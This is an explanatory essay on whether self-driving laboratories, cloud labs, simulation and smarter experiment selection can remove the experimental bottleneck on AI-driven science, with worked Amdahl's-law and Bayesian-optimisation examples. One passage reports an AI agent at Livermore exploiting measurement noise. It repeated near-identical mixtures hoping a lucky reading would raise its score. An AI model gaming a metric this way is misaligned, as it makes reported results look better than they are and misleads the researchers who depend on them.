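# Can simulation, self-driving laboratories and cloud labs remove the experimental bottleneck on AI-driven science?

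## What is the experimental bottleneck, and how do defenders of fast AI-driven science reply?

The experimental bottleneck is the limit that physical experiments put on the rate of scientific discovery. Experiments take time, a laboratory can run only so many of them, and each one provides limited information. AI systems have become very fast at the parts of research done on a computer, such as reading the literature, forming hypotheses and analysing data, and some of the people who build these systems expect discovery as a whole to speed up in a similar way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that the time needed to design a drug, now ten years on average, could shrink to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote him in *AI in Science*, but warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a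 long time, however much the other stages of research improve.

Chemists search for a drug candidate, a molecule promising enough for safety studies and then human trials, in rounds. They design a few molecules, make and test them, and use the results to design the next few. In *Query Matters*, Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) calculate that each round must take 13 days. A new molecule needs about six chemical reactions on average, and they allow one day per reaction, which they consider a significant underestimate of the time needed for awkward chemistry, plus a week for the biological test. A project of 150 rounds would then last 1,950 days, more than five years. The same team ran 150 rounds entirely on a computer in just under 94 hours, replacing the chemistry and the biological test with a calculated score for how well each molecule fits its target protein.

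The contrast between five years and four days illustrates the objection. The objection has three parts, which are worth separating because different replies address them.

Much of the time an experiment takes depends on what is being studied. Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, an analysis of how engineers modify living organisms, treated the time needed to test something in a living organism as a fixed limit. Even tests outside living cells take hours, and he expected them to make sequential work only about ten times faster than with ordinary cell culture. Mouse experiments are slower because breeding a colony with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give a first useful result only once the animals have aged, as the biologist Ran Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. These waits add up when there is serial dependence, meaning that nobody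 can design one experiment until an earlier one has finished, and this turns 13 days into five years.

The waits grow longer once a drug reaches patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July 2026 that the company's record times for going from nothing to a drug candidate are 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The late-stage trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030.

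Instruments, materials and staff also limit a laboratory's throughput, the number of experiments it completes per unit of time. Williams and colleagues started from a pool of 3,065,097 possible molecules, all built on a single chemical core. A team that made ten per round would make 1,500 in 150 rounds, or about 0.05% of the pool. Blekhman adds the waiting lists for shared facilities and the delivery times for reagents and specialised instruments. An AI system that proposes ten times as many good molecules removes none of these limits and makes the queue for testing longer.

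Finally, some facts come only from measurement. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first molecules tested on the way to rentosertib included a series that bound the target protein tightly. Further laboratory tests showed that the leading compounds barely dissolved and broke down quickly in liver preparations, so the chemists had to rework them. Better software might have predicted those faults. In other cases, the existing data fit several answers equally well, and reasoning alone cannot show which is right.

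### The arithmetic of a partly accelerated project

The standard way to put numbers on the objection comes from computer engineering. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of that time goes on work that AI can speed up. If AI makes that work *s* times faster, it shrinks to *p*/*s*, while the remaining 1 − *p* stays as it was. The speed-up of the whole project, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

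*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law. If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.0006 = 0.4006 of its original time. That makes it about 2.5 times faster, so ten years of work would still take about four. Thinking ten times faster would already give a speed-up of about 2.2, and infinitely fast thinking would give only 2.5, because the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the original time spent thinking.

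| Share of the project that speeds up (*p*) | Speed-up of the whole if that share runs 1,000 times faster | Ceiling, however fast that share runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |

The formula's result depends almost entirely on *p*, and people who use it pick very different values, none of them measured. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses 90% for pure mathematics and 30% for commercial aviation, where engineers must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a biomedical project, in which case AI barely shortens it.

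Some durations are available for drugs. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) puts the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it reaches a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years by the traditional route. At the most favourable end of each range, reaching a candidate would take one year instead of four, which would shorten a 12-year path to nine years and make the drug's arrival 1.33 times faster.

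Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments themselves stay the same. Duraisamy allows that the proportions could shift once AI passes some threshold, and Beal's analysis gives a reason they might. Within one round of biological engineering, design typically takes minutes or hours while building and testing take days or weeks, so *p* looks tiny. But the length of a project is the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round, and bad design choices add rounds. Beal therefore attributes the time lost in a fruitless round to design, even though nearly all of it was spent in the lab. By that accounting, better thinking can reduce laboratory time. Soares and Yudkowsky press this point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, arguing that thought can often replace a test.

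### Amodei's five limits on the returns to intelligence

Amdahl's law groups together everything that AI cannot speed up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes five factors that would limit the benefit of further increases in intelligence once intelligence is already very high.

The speed of the outside world causes the waits already described, because cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another. Amodei illustrates the need for data with particle physics, where there are plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intrinsic complexity matters because some systems are chaotic, and even a vastly better predictor could forecast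 them only slightly further ahead. Constraints from humans include the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws also set limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Laboratory capacity has no separate heading here, although the accelerator example comes close to covering it. The human constraints apply to much more than experiments. In medicine, human and experimental constraints are hard to separate because a clinical trial is both an experiment and a legal requirement.

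Amodei expects the factors on the list to limit AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, except for physical laws, which it can never get around. For example, researchers might use AI to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, to build instruments that collect the missing data, or to improve the clinical trial system. He therefore accepts much of the objection but still guesses that AI will make major biological discoveries come at least ten times faster. Because he has in mind an AI that would design experiments, direct them through robots or human staff, and invent new methods of measurement as well as analyse data, his *p* in Amdahl's law is much larger than Blekhman's.

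### A chemist's version of the objection

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, has spent the past decade on the gap between designing molecules and making them. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls this the "execution gap". He grants that AI has accelerated design but writes that "the bottleneck to practical impact is not a lack of ideas". Making and testing the molecules is the slow part. Many take months or years to synthesise, and the ones that AI models scored highest often underperform once made. Coley regards experiments as the final test, even as predictions improve.

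Some of Coley's evidence comes from a robotic platform he helped build as a graduate student, which made drug molecules through reactions that an AI system had planned. He says it worked, but only within narrow limits. AI-generated recipes still lack much of the detail a machine needs, and he compares them to the classroom exercise of writing instructions for a robot to make a sandwich. Powders stick, liquids turn out too viscous, and a reaction that succeeds may still give an ambiguous result. These problems arise before any trial in people, which he expressly sets aside.

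Coley's testimony is more useful because he supports automation. He wants investment in autonomous laboratories because he thinks execution is the hard part. Blekhman makes a related point about Capable, a start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put veterinarians on standby. Some of the delay in an ordinary laboratory therefore comes from queues and paperwork, which better organisation can reduce even where the biology cannot go faster.

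### The replies

Defenders of fast progress go after the slow share of the project directly, and the worked case shows why. Once thinking has become 1,000 times faster, experiments fill more than 99% of the time that remains, so a saving there passes almost whole to the project. If the project then needed half as many experiments, the total speed-up would rise from 2.5 to about 5. If instead each experiment ran ten times faster, it would rise to about 25. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), make most of the usual replies within a few paragraphs. There are five:

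- Select experiments better. Software or a very capable AI researcher picks the experiments that should teach the most, so a project needs fewer of them; this reply addresses time, and it also relieves capacity.
- Run experiments faster with robots. In a self-driving laboratory, or autonomous lab, software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out, which OpenAI says cuts the loop of designing, making and testing "from months to days"; the target is again time, together with the limits on capacity that come from human working hours.
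- Add shared capacity. A cloud lab lets many users operate its instruments remotely through software, with or without AI choosing the experiments, so that a research group can run more experiments than its own benches allow; this goes to capacity alone.
- Run experiments in parallel. A laboratory that tests a thousand molecules at once waits one test's length instead of a thousand, so this reply addresses time wherever the experiments do not depend on one another, and it needs more capacity to work.
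- Simulate. If a computed result matches the physical one closely enough, researchers can skip the experiment, and with it the wait and the queue; this is the only reply that disputes the claim that some facts come solely from measurement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that science overall could speed up even if the experimental bottleneck remains. They say the overall rate of progress is an average across fields, so fast enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas such as computational biology could deliver "a century in a decade" even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress.

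## How does a self-driving laboratory work?

A self-driving laboratory runs experiments in a loop, using software that draws on each result to help choose the next experiment. Most are used in chemistry and materials science to search for the recipe or reaction conditions that give the best measurable result, such as the highest yield. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its robot mixes food colouring until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a target sample.

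### One round of the loop

The researchers first had to express the goal in numbers and decide what the software could change. The goal was to bring the mixture's absorbance at three wavelengths of light as close as possible to the target's. The software could change the volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water, which had to add up to 250 microlitres. These decisions limit what a laboratory can find. The Livermore software, for example, could not have tried a green dye because the robot had none.

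The robot began with 12 random mixtures to give the software some initial data. In each later round, the software fitted a statistical model to all the results so far and used it to choose the next mixture. A program translated that choice into machine instructions, such as how much to draw from each reservoir and which of the plate's 96 small wells to fill. The robot took a fresh pipette tip, dispensed the liquids, mixed them and passed the plate to an instrument that measured absorbance. The software compared the reading with the target, added the reading to the data and began the next round. Each campaign, a series of experiments towards one goal, consisted of 48 mixtures and took about four hours without human intervention.

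The physical work took about 4.5 minutes per round and choosing the next mixture took about 16 seconds, so making that choice instantly would shorten the campaign by only about 6%. Choosing better mixtures could save much more time by reducing the number of rounds, the point Beal made about biological engineering.

Interpreting a result is often harder than it was at Livermore. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model sets up and supervises campaigns. The first experiment in one of its chemistry campaigns gave a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as valid. Either the reaction had made no product or the analysis had missed it. The system had to examine the raw spectrum to establish that there was no product. If a laboratory passes such numbers to its model unchecked, the model can treat a failed measurement as a failed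 reaction.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

The usual way to choose the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each experiment is expensive and data are scarce. A model predicts the result of every untested condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule called an acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

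The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For each untested condition, it produces a bell curve of possible results, with a mean μ (the prediction) and a standard deviation σ (the uncertainty).

Take an invented reaction in which a chemist wants the highest yield and can change only the temperature. Before any experiment, the model predicts a 40% yield at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The chemist then runs the reaction at 50 °C and gets 60%, which is 20 points above the prediction. How far this should change the prediction for another temperature depends on the correlation *r* between the results at the two temperatures. A common choice is *r* = exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between the temperatures and ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose that ℓ is 30 °C and that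 the measurement has no error. The updated prediction and uncertainty are then:

μ = 40 + 20*r*

σ = 15√(1 − *r*²)

At 70 °C, *r* is 0.80, so the predicted yield rises from 40% to 56% and the uncertainty falls from 15 points to 9. At 150 °C, *r* is almost zero, so the prediction barely changes. With more results, the Gaussian process weights each one by solving a set of linear equations.

A widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. The improvement is the amount by which a new result beats the best one so far, *f*\*, and it counts as zero if the new result is no better. Averaging the improvement over the whole bell curve gives:

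EI = (μ − *f*\*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *f*\*)/σ

Φ(*z*) is the probability that the experiment beats the current best, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. A higher prediction or a larger uncertainty raises the score. For 70 °C, *z* is (56 − 60)/9 = −0.44, so Φ(*z*) is 0.33 and φ(*z*) is 0.36. The expected improvement is −4 × 0.33 + 9 × 0.36, or about 1.9 percentage points. The table compares 70 °C with two other candidates.

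| Candidate | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 58.9% | 4.9 | 41% | 1.4 |
| 70 °C | 56.0% | 9.0 | 33% | 1.9 |
| 150 °C | 40.1% | 15.0 | 9% | 0.6 |

The method picks 70 °C. The reaction at 60 °C has a higher predicted yield and a better chance of setting a new record, but any improvement would probably be small. The yield at 150 °C is the most uncertain, but that doesn't make up for its low predicted value. The reaction at 70 °C still has a two in three chance of giving no improvement, but its result would refine the model's predictions for the next round.

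The Livermore software used the same similarity formula and a variant of expected improvement, with a separate Gaussian process for each wavelength. It matched two of its three targets within measurement error, after 21 and 34 mixtures. On the third, it settled into a narrow range of red mixtures and had not found a match after 48.

A Gaussian process normally takes only numbers as input, with no information about what they represent. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own laboratory in Liverpool in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* In 2020 the group used Bayesian optimisation to improve a mixture that produces hydrogen from water under light. Three of the ten possible ingredients were dyes, and all three made the mixture worse. The algorithm learned this separately for each dye and could not infer that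 dyes in general were likely to be harmful. With 100 dyes to choose from, it would still have assessed them one by one.

Real laboratories differ from the textbook setting in other ways. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that instruments drift and reagents age, so the same recipe may give a different result a week later. Some mixtures are too thick for a robot to pipette. Many laboratories run experiments in batches, so the software must choose several experiments before seeing the results of any of them.

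### Machines, control software and people

The hardware depends on the material. Laboratories handle liquids with pipetting robots known as liquid handlers. At A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic materials, robot arms move powders in and out of furnaces, and an X-ray instrument identifies the product. In a flow reactor, the reagents react as pumps push them through narrow tubing, so an instrument can analyse the product as it comes out. Tubes, fixed robot arms or mobile robots carry samples between machines.

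Control software connects the planner to these machines. It checks that a request is possible, reserves the equipment and records what happened. Möller and colleagues ran their chemistry campaign on a flow platform called RoboChem-Flex. Its settings listed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the installed lamp had only five levels. The agent found the discrepancy in the platform's technical description and restricted its choices to those five. The control software rejects conditions that the equipment cannot produce, and it will not start until a technician has confirmed that the vials are in the right places. Such software can also limit capacity. The team's link to a second platform, which measures droplets, could not match results to requests when several were pending, so experiments had to run one at a time.

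People still choose the goal and the variables, prepare the materials and repair the equipment. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* describes a workflow in Liverpool with six automated stations. Before the workflow could test anything, the researchers had to make some of the catalysts themselves, in a procedure that included 72 hours of stirring. They also replaced the stock solutions at least every four days. The RoboChem-Flex campaign lasted 128 hours, but the platform worked for only 34. It was idle mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop while people prepared the hardware.

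### Automation and autonomy

An automated laboratory carries out a procedure without manual work, and an autonomous one also changes the plan in response to its results. A machine that tests 1,000 molecules from a fixed list is automated. It would be autonomous if it used the results from the first 100 to choose which molecules to test next. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) compares automation to a toy slot car that sets its own speed on a fixed track, and autonomy to a self-driving car in a city. Automation addresses the experimental bottleneck mainly by increasing throughput, while autonomy can reduce the number of experiments a project needs.

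Several groups have proposed levels of laboratory autonomy, modelled on those for cars, but their scales differ. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) places A-Lab at the fourth of five levels, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places it at the fifth and highest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses a stricter scale, from 0 to 5. A laboratory that runs its own loop within a question and a set of options chosen by people, as the Livermore robot does, is at level 3. Level 5 requires a system that identifies important problems and invents new experimental methods by itself, and King says no existing system matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist.

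### From Adam to language-model agents

In papers from 2004 and 2009, Ross King's group described Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied what yeast genes do. Adam stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam looked for the correct explanation, whereas most later laboratories look for the best recipe. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand.

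Eve, its 2015 successor, worked on early-stage drug discovery, testing compounds and using the results to choose the next ones. King regards it as the origin of the modern self-driving laboratory. The evidence that this approach saved money is weaker than the evidence that it worked, because the economic comparison was made by replaying existing test results, not by running new experiments.

The Liverpool hydrogen project of 2020 used a mobile robot to run Bayesian optimisation on real samples around the clock. A person still had to define the problem and write the code. In 2023 Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, took over some of that work. Given a request in plain language, it could search the web, read the instructions for laboratory equipment, write code and run the experiment. Its tasks included improving a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two molecules. Later agents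 have worked for longer, and one built on GPT-5 ran six rounds of experiments on protein production through a cloud lab. Others now operate microscopes and the X-ray instruments at large research facilities.

### What a language model adds

Language models can help set up the campaign. Bayesian optimisation normally needs a specialist to turn a scientific aim into variables, limits and a score, and then connect the software to the machines. In Möller and colleagues' system, a language model does this from a plain-language request. An ordinary program then runs the repeated rounds of optimisation and calls the language model again when something needs interpreting.

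For the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the operator asked for a high yield under environmentally friendly conditions. The agent devised its own "green score" based on the amounts of catalyst, reagents and light. When the operator later asked for yield alone, the agent reused the earlier results in a new campaign. The best yield rose from 30% to 58.8% in 23 experiments. A campaign directed by people on the same platform reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, or 63.9% for the same spending on consumables as the agent's. The agent's campaign used less specialist work and material and was 13% cheaper overall, even though the language model cost more than the chemistry.

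A language model can also use knowledge of chemistry to choose even the first experiment. Cissé and colleagues tested how much this helps on a simulated version of the hydrogen problem, where the best possible production rate was 28.37 micromoles per hour. They gave each method 150 experiments and repeated the test 20 times. Bayesian optimisation alone reached an average of 11.6 micromoles per hour, compared with 25.3 when combined with OpenAI's o3 model and 26.2 for o3 alone.

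Much of the difference arose in the early experiments. Bayesian optimisation alone spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, while the language models used theirs to test ideas such as adding a base. After 25 experiments, the average was 0.6 for Bayesian optimisation alone and between 7.5 and 12.5 for the five combinations with a language model. A more advanced form of Bayesian optimisation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

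At Livermore, Qin and colleagues removed this advantage. They gave the same task to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but called the variables only *x* and *y*, so it could not draw on knowledge of colour. It matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The agent first tried equal amounts of all four liquids, then each liquid alone, and then fitted curves to the results. It had access to Bayesian optimisation software but never used it. The competing method starts with 12 random mixtures, and the agent made two of its three matches in fewer than that, so better initial mixtures probably explain part of its lead. One run per method and target is too few to show which method is better in general.

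Language models can also replace the Gaussian process. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) had language models predict results, with uncertainties, from written descriptions of experiments. They then used those predictions for Bayesian optimisation.

### New kinds of error

A language model may choose experiments based on its prior knowledge and ignore the laboratory's results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) randomly shuffled the results shown to language-model agents, so that the results no longer matched the experiments. The agents performed just as well, which means they had not been learning from the results. Newer models make more use of results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested several on experiments that switch genes off, and all of them performed worse without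 the results of earlier rounds. A model trained specifically to adapt to results still outperformed them.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead a campaign. In one of the Liverpool simulations, GPT-5 found papers on dyes that help similar catalysts and used early experiments to test three dyes. It later concluded, wrongly, that adding a base was harmful, although the best mixture contains two bases. The run's final result was about half of GPT-5's average. Journals make the mistake with dyes more likely because they favour positive results. Many papers report that dyes help, and only the Liverpool group's own 2020 paper reports that these three do not.

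Other errors arise in the code an agent writes. On the droplet platform, the goal was a liquid whose droplets met the surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value. When one requested mixture proved impossible to prepare, this false reading steered the next eight suggestions away from ethanol-rich mixtures, which gave the best results. The same thing happened when a slightly displaced light spoiled two measurements. The agent eventually found the mistake in its program and restarted with only the valid results. It ended at 67.8°, just outside the target range.

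Once the agent at Livermore was close to the target, it exploited measurement noise by repeating almost identical mixtures so that a lucky reading might improve its score. This did no harm in a test with food colouring, but in a real project the same behaviour could make the best reported result look better than it is.

Wrong instructions can also damage equipment or create a hazard, so some designers restrict what an agent may do. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that has no direct access to the instrument and can choose measurements only within limits researchers have approved. The agent correctly identified the best of the reagents it compared and detected when samples had failed to transfer.

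Such limits do not guard against poor scientific judgement. In the Liverpool comparison of a language model with chemists, each side had 160 experiments to improve a catalyst mixture with 25 variables. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, while the model needed about one hour and completed experiments at twice the rate. But Möller and colleagues report that the model concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists' best catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

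## How many experiments can better reasoning and selection save?

A project needs fewer experiments if existing data contain part of the answer, or if each new experiment yields more information. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, expect large savings of both kinds. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even very fast minds would have to wait for some results, but think the wait would be much shorter than it seems because "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results".

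### Thinking instead of testing

Soares and Yudkowsky list several ways a good enough reasoner could spend less time on experiments. It might notice that earlier observations already settle the question. It might find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests and combine the results. It might change many things in one experiment and then work out which change caused which effect, which is useful when analysis is easy and laboratory time is scarce. It might build a tool that speeds up the work, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list. Or it might skip the test and build a device that works if any one of its ten best guesses is right.

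People already put more thought into each experiment when experiments are expensive. Software engineers test constantly because testing is cheap, while space probe designers check their work at length and fit in as many instruments as they can. It is harder to establish how many experiments this saves, and the two main historical cases give only limited help.

The first is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers confirmed that the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of 1919, after a wait that Soares and Yudkowsky count as eight years. They argue that the wait delayed nothing, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The eight years presumably run from 1911, when an early version of the theory predicted only half the correct bending. Einstein corrected it by further reasoning before anyone had measured the effect,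 which supports their argument.

Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift since 1859, so the case does show that old data can contain an answer nobody has recognised, but it doesn't show how often this happens. For decades astronomers had a reasonable rival explanation, an unseen planet, and the same idea had already led them to Neptune. General relativity is also a success picked in hindsight, from a field where a few equations account for a wide range of observations. Chemists have no comparable theory that predicts how quickly the liver will break down a new molecule.

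The other case is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Researchers had found faster ways to read the DNA, but they still had to read it, so the case is better evidence for speeding up experiments than for doing without them.

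Building for every possibility works in fewer cases. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so that the system would work either way. That was practical because there were only two possibilities and a spare clock was cheap, but a doctor choosing among ten candidate drugs cannot give a patient all of them.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct way to find out how much old data can yield. They would give an AI system everything known before a past breakthrough and nothing learned later, then see whether it could make the breakthrough itself.

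### The limits on what a reasoner can learn

No amount of thought can extract information that the data do not contain. Suppose a scientist is weighing hypothesis A against hypothesis B. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of new data:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The blogger titotal examines an extreme claim by Yudkowsky that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might think of the theory, but the frames would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. For a falling apple, the two differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall, which the webcam could not detect. A reasoner could still favour the simpler theory, but that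 preference belongs in the odds it held before seeing the frames.

The information one test can provide is also limited. A test with *k* possible outcomes yields at most log₂(*k*) bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Singling out one of *N* equally likely hypotheses takes log₂(*N*) bits.

Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes 9.97 bits of information, and a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit, so a scientist limited to such tests needs ten to be sure of an answer. Ten are enough if each test rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses, leaving 500, then 250, and so on. Checking the hypotheses one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. Good selection therefore cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 50, and even a perfect reasoner could not do noticeably better with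 the same tests and the same starting knowledge.

Changing either of those helps. If old data rule out all but ten hypotheses, four tests are enough. If an instrument can distinguish 32 results instead of two, two readings could be enough, because 32 × 32 is 1,024. Several of Soares and Yudkowsky's mechanisms work in one of these two ways, so the limit does not refute them. But real experiments are usually less favourable than the example, because measurements contain errors and there may be no test that divides the hypotheses evenly. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a test yields at most 0.53 bits, so near-certainty takes at least about 19 tests.

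*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a starting list of candidate laws matters. Language models had to work out the laws of simulated systems, some taken from recent papers and some deliberately altered. Given a formula combining two candidate laws, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the right one in over 95% of runs after a single measurement. Without candidates, success stayed near zero for the first two measurements and rose mainly after the fourth. GPT-6 Astra also chose its early measurements poorly. For the altered laws, it succeeded in 31% of runs within eight measurements of its own choice, compared with 65% with eight that the researchers had fixed in advance.

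When they have more room to experiment, the best models benefit from choosing their own experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with invented physics and compared experiments the models chose with random ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments, but open-weight models did about as well with either. Opus 4.7 worked out the physics of half the worlds within five attempts. Models failed mainly because they had experimented too little. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that performance on a similar test rose sharply over six months, although the gains varied by field.

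### Savings in self-driving laboratories

Researchers who work on real materials usually measure the saving in one of two ways. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested strategy needs. The enhancement factor is the tested strategy's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference strategy's best result after the same number.

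Suppose random choice takes 120 experiments to reach an 80% yield, while Bayesian optimisation takes 20. The acceleration factor is 120/20, or 6. If random choice had reached a 64% yield after 20 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point would be 80/64, or 1.25.

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 such comparisons from 42 studies. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger in problems with more variables. Random sampling becomes less effective as variables are added. If good results require each variable to be in the right fifth of its range, a random experiment succeeds one time in five with one variable but only one in 625 with four. Extra variables reduce performance less for an algorithm that learns which direction improves the results.

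The enhancement factor usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. After that, random sampling gradually caught up. The factor was often only between 1 and 2 when calculated from the best measured property. It cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the typical one, so for a reaction with a typical yield of 50%, it cannot exceed 2.

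In a 2020 study described in the review, Rohr and colleagues tested selection algorithms on existing measurements of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts for producing oxygen from water. Each "experiment" consisted of picking a catalyst and looking up its activity. The best method needed up to 20 times fewer picks than random choice to find a top catalyst. The review's table gives factors of 10 for two of the statistical models and 5 for a simpler one, so the choice of algorithm alone changed the saving considerably.

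### What a factor of 6 leaves out

The project in the earlier example spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and the number of experiments falls by a factor of 6, the project becomes about 15 times faster, compared with 2.5 times if the number of experiments stays the same. But the factor of 6 assumes the scientists had been choosing their experiments at random. If the new method cuts the number of experiments they actually ran by a factor of only 1.3, the project becomes 3.2 times faster.

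The baseline therefore matters a great deal. Adesiji and colleagues list 33 acceleration factors individually, and sorting them by reference strategy gives the following:

| Reference strategy | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Evenly spread sampling | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

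Two cases are far too few to establish how many experiments an algorithm saves compared with a scientist. One is a simulated search for the best temperature, where experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten. The search had only one variable, so there was little to save. The other compares human choice with random search, so it doesn't test an optimiser. The 2025 review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* similarly argues that language models should be compared with established optimisation methods, not random search.

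Of the 33 factors, 19 come from replaying old data, 7 from computer models and 7 from new physical experiments. Researchers can easily repeat a replay many times, but the algorithm can choose only conditions that somebody has already tested.

Reported savings from physical campaigns can leave out some of the experiments required. One of the largest, a factor of 37.5, comes from Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. It first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine variables. Its optimiser then beat the best of them within four rounds, so the factor is 150 divided by 4. But the optimiser had learned from those 150 experiments. If its total includes them, the optimiser saved nothing on this campaign, although the trained model might save experiments later. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks also often omit the experiments needed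 to set the ranges of the variables and to develop the laboratory.

The factor can also depend on the target chosen. The table lists one campaign to design tough 3D-printed structures twice, with factors of 18 and 56, because the two calculations use different targets.

The fair way to measure a selection algorithm's contribution is to compare it with random sampling, though some papers instead emphasise how little of the search space was tested. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a campaign that tested 107 of 4,500 possible catalyst mixtures, about 2%, and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%. Random sampling reached 75%, also without testing every mixture, so the algorithm contributed 13 percentage points.

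All these benchmarks also start after people have chosen the goal, the variables and their ranges, so they measure how quickly a method finds a good recipe within those ranges. A factor of 6 on such a task is weak evidence of how many experiments it takes to discover why a disease develops, or to realise that the original question was the wrong one.

### Algorithms against experts

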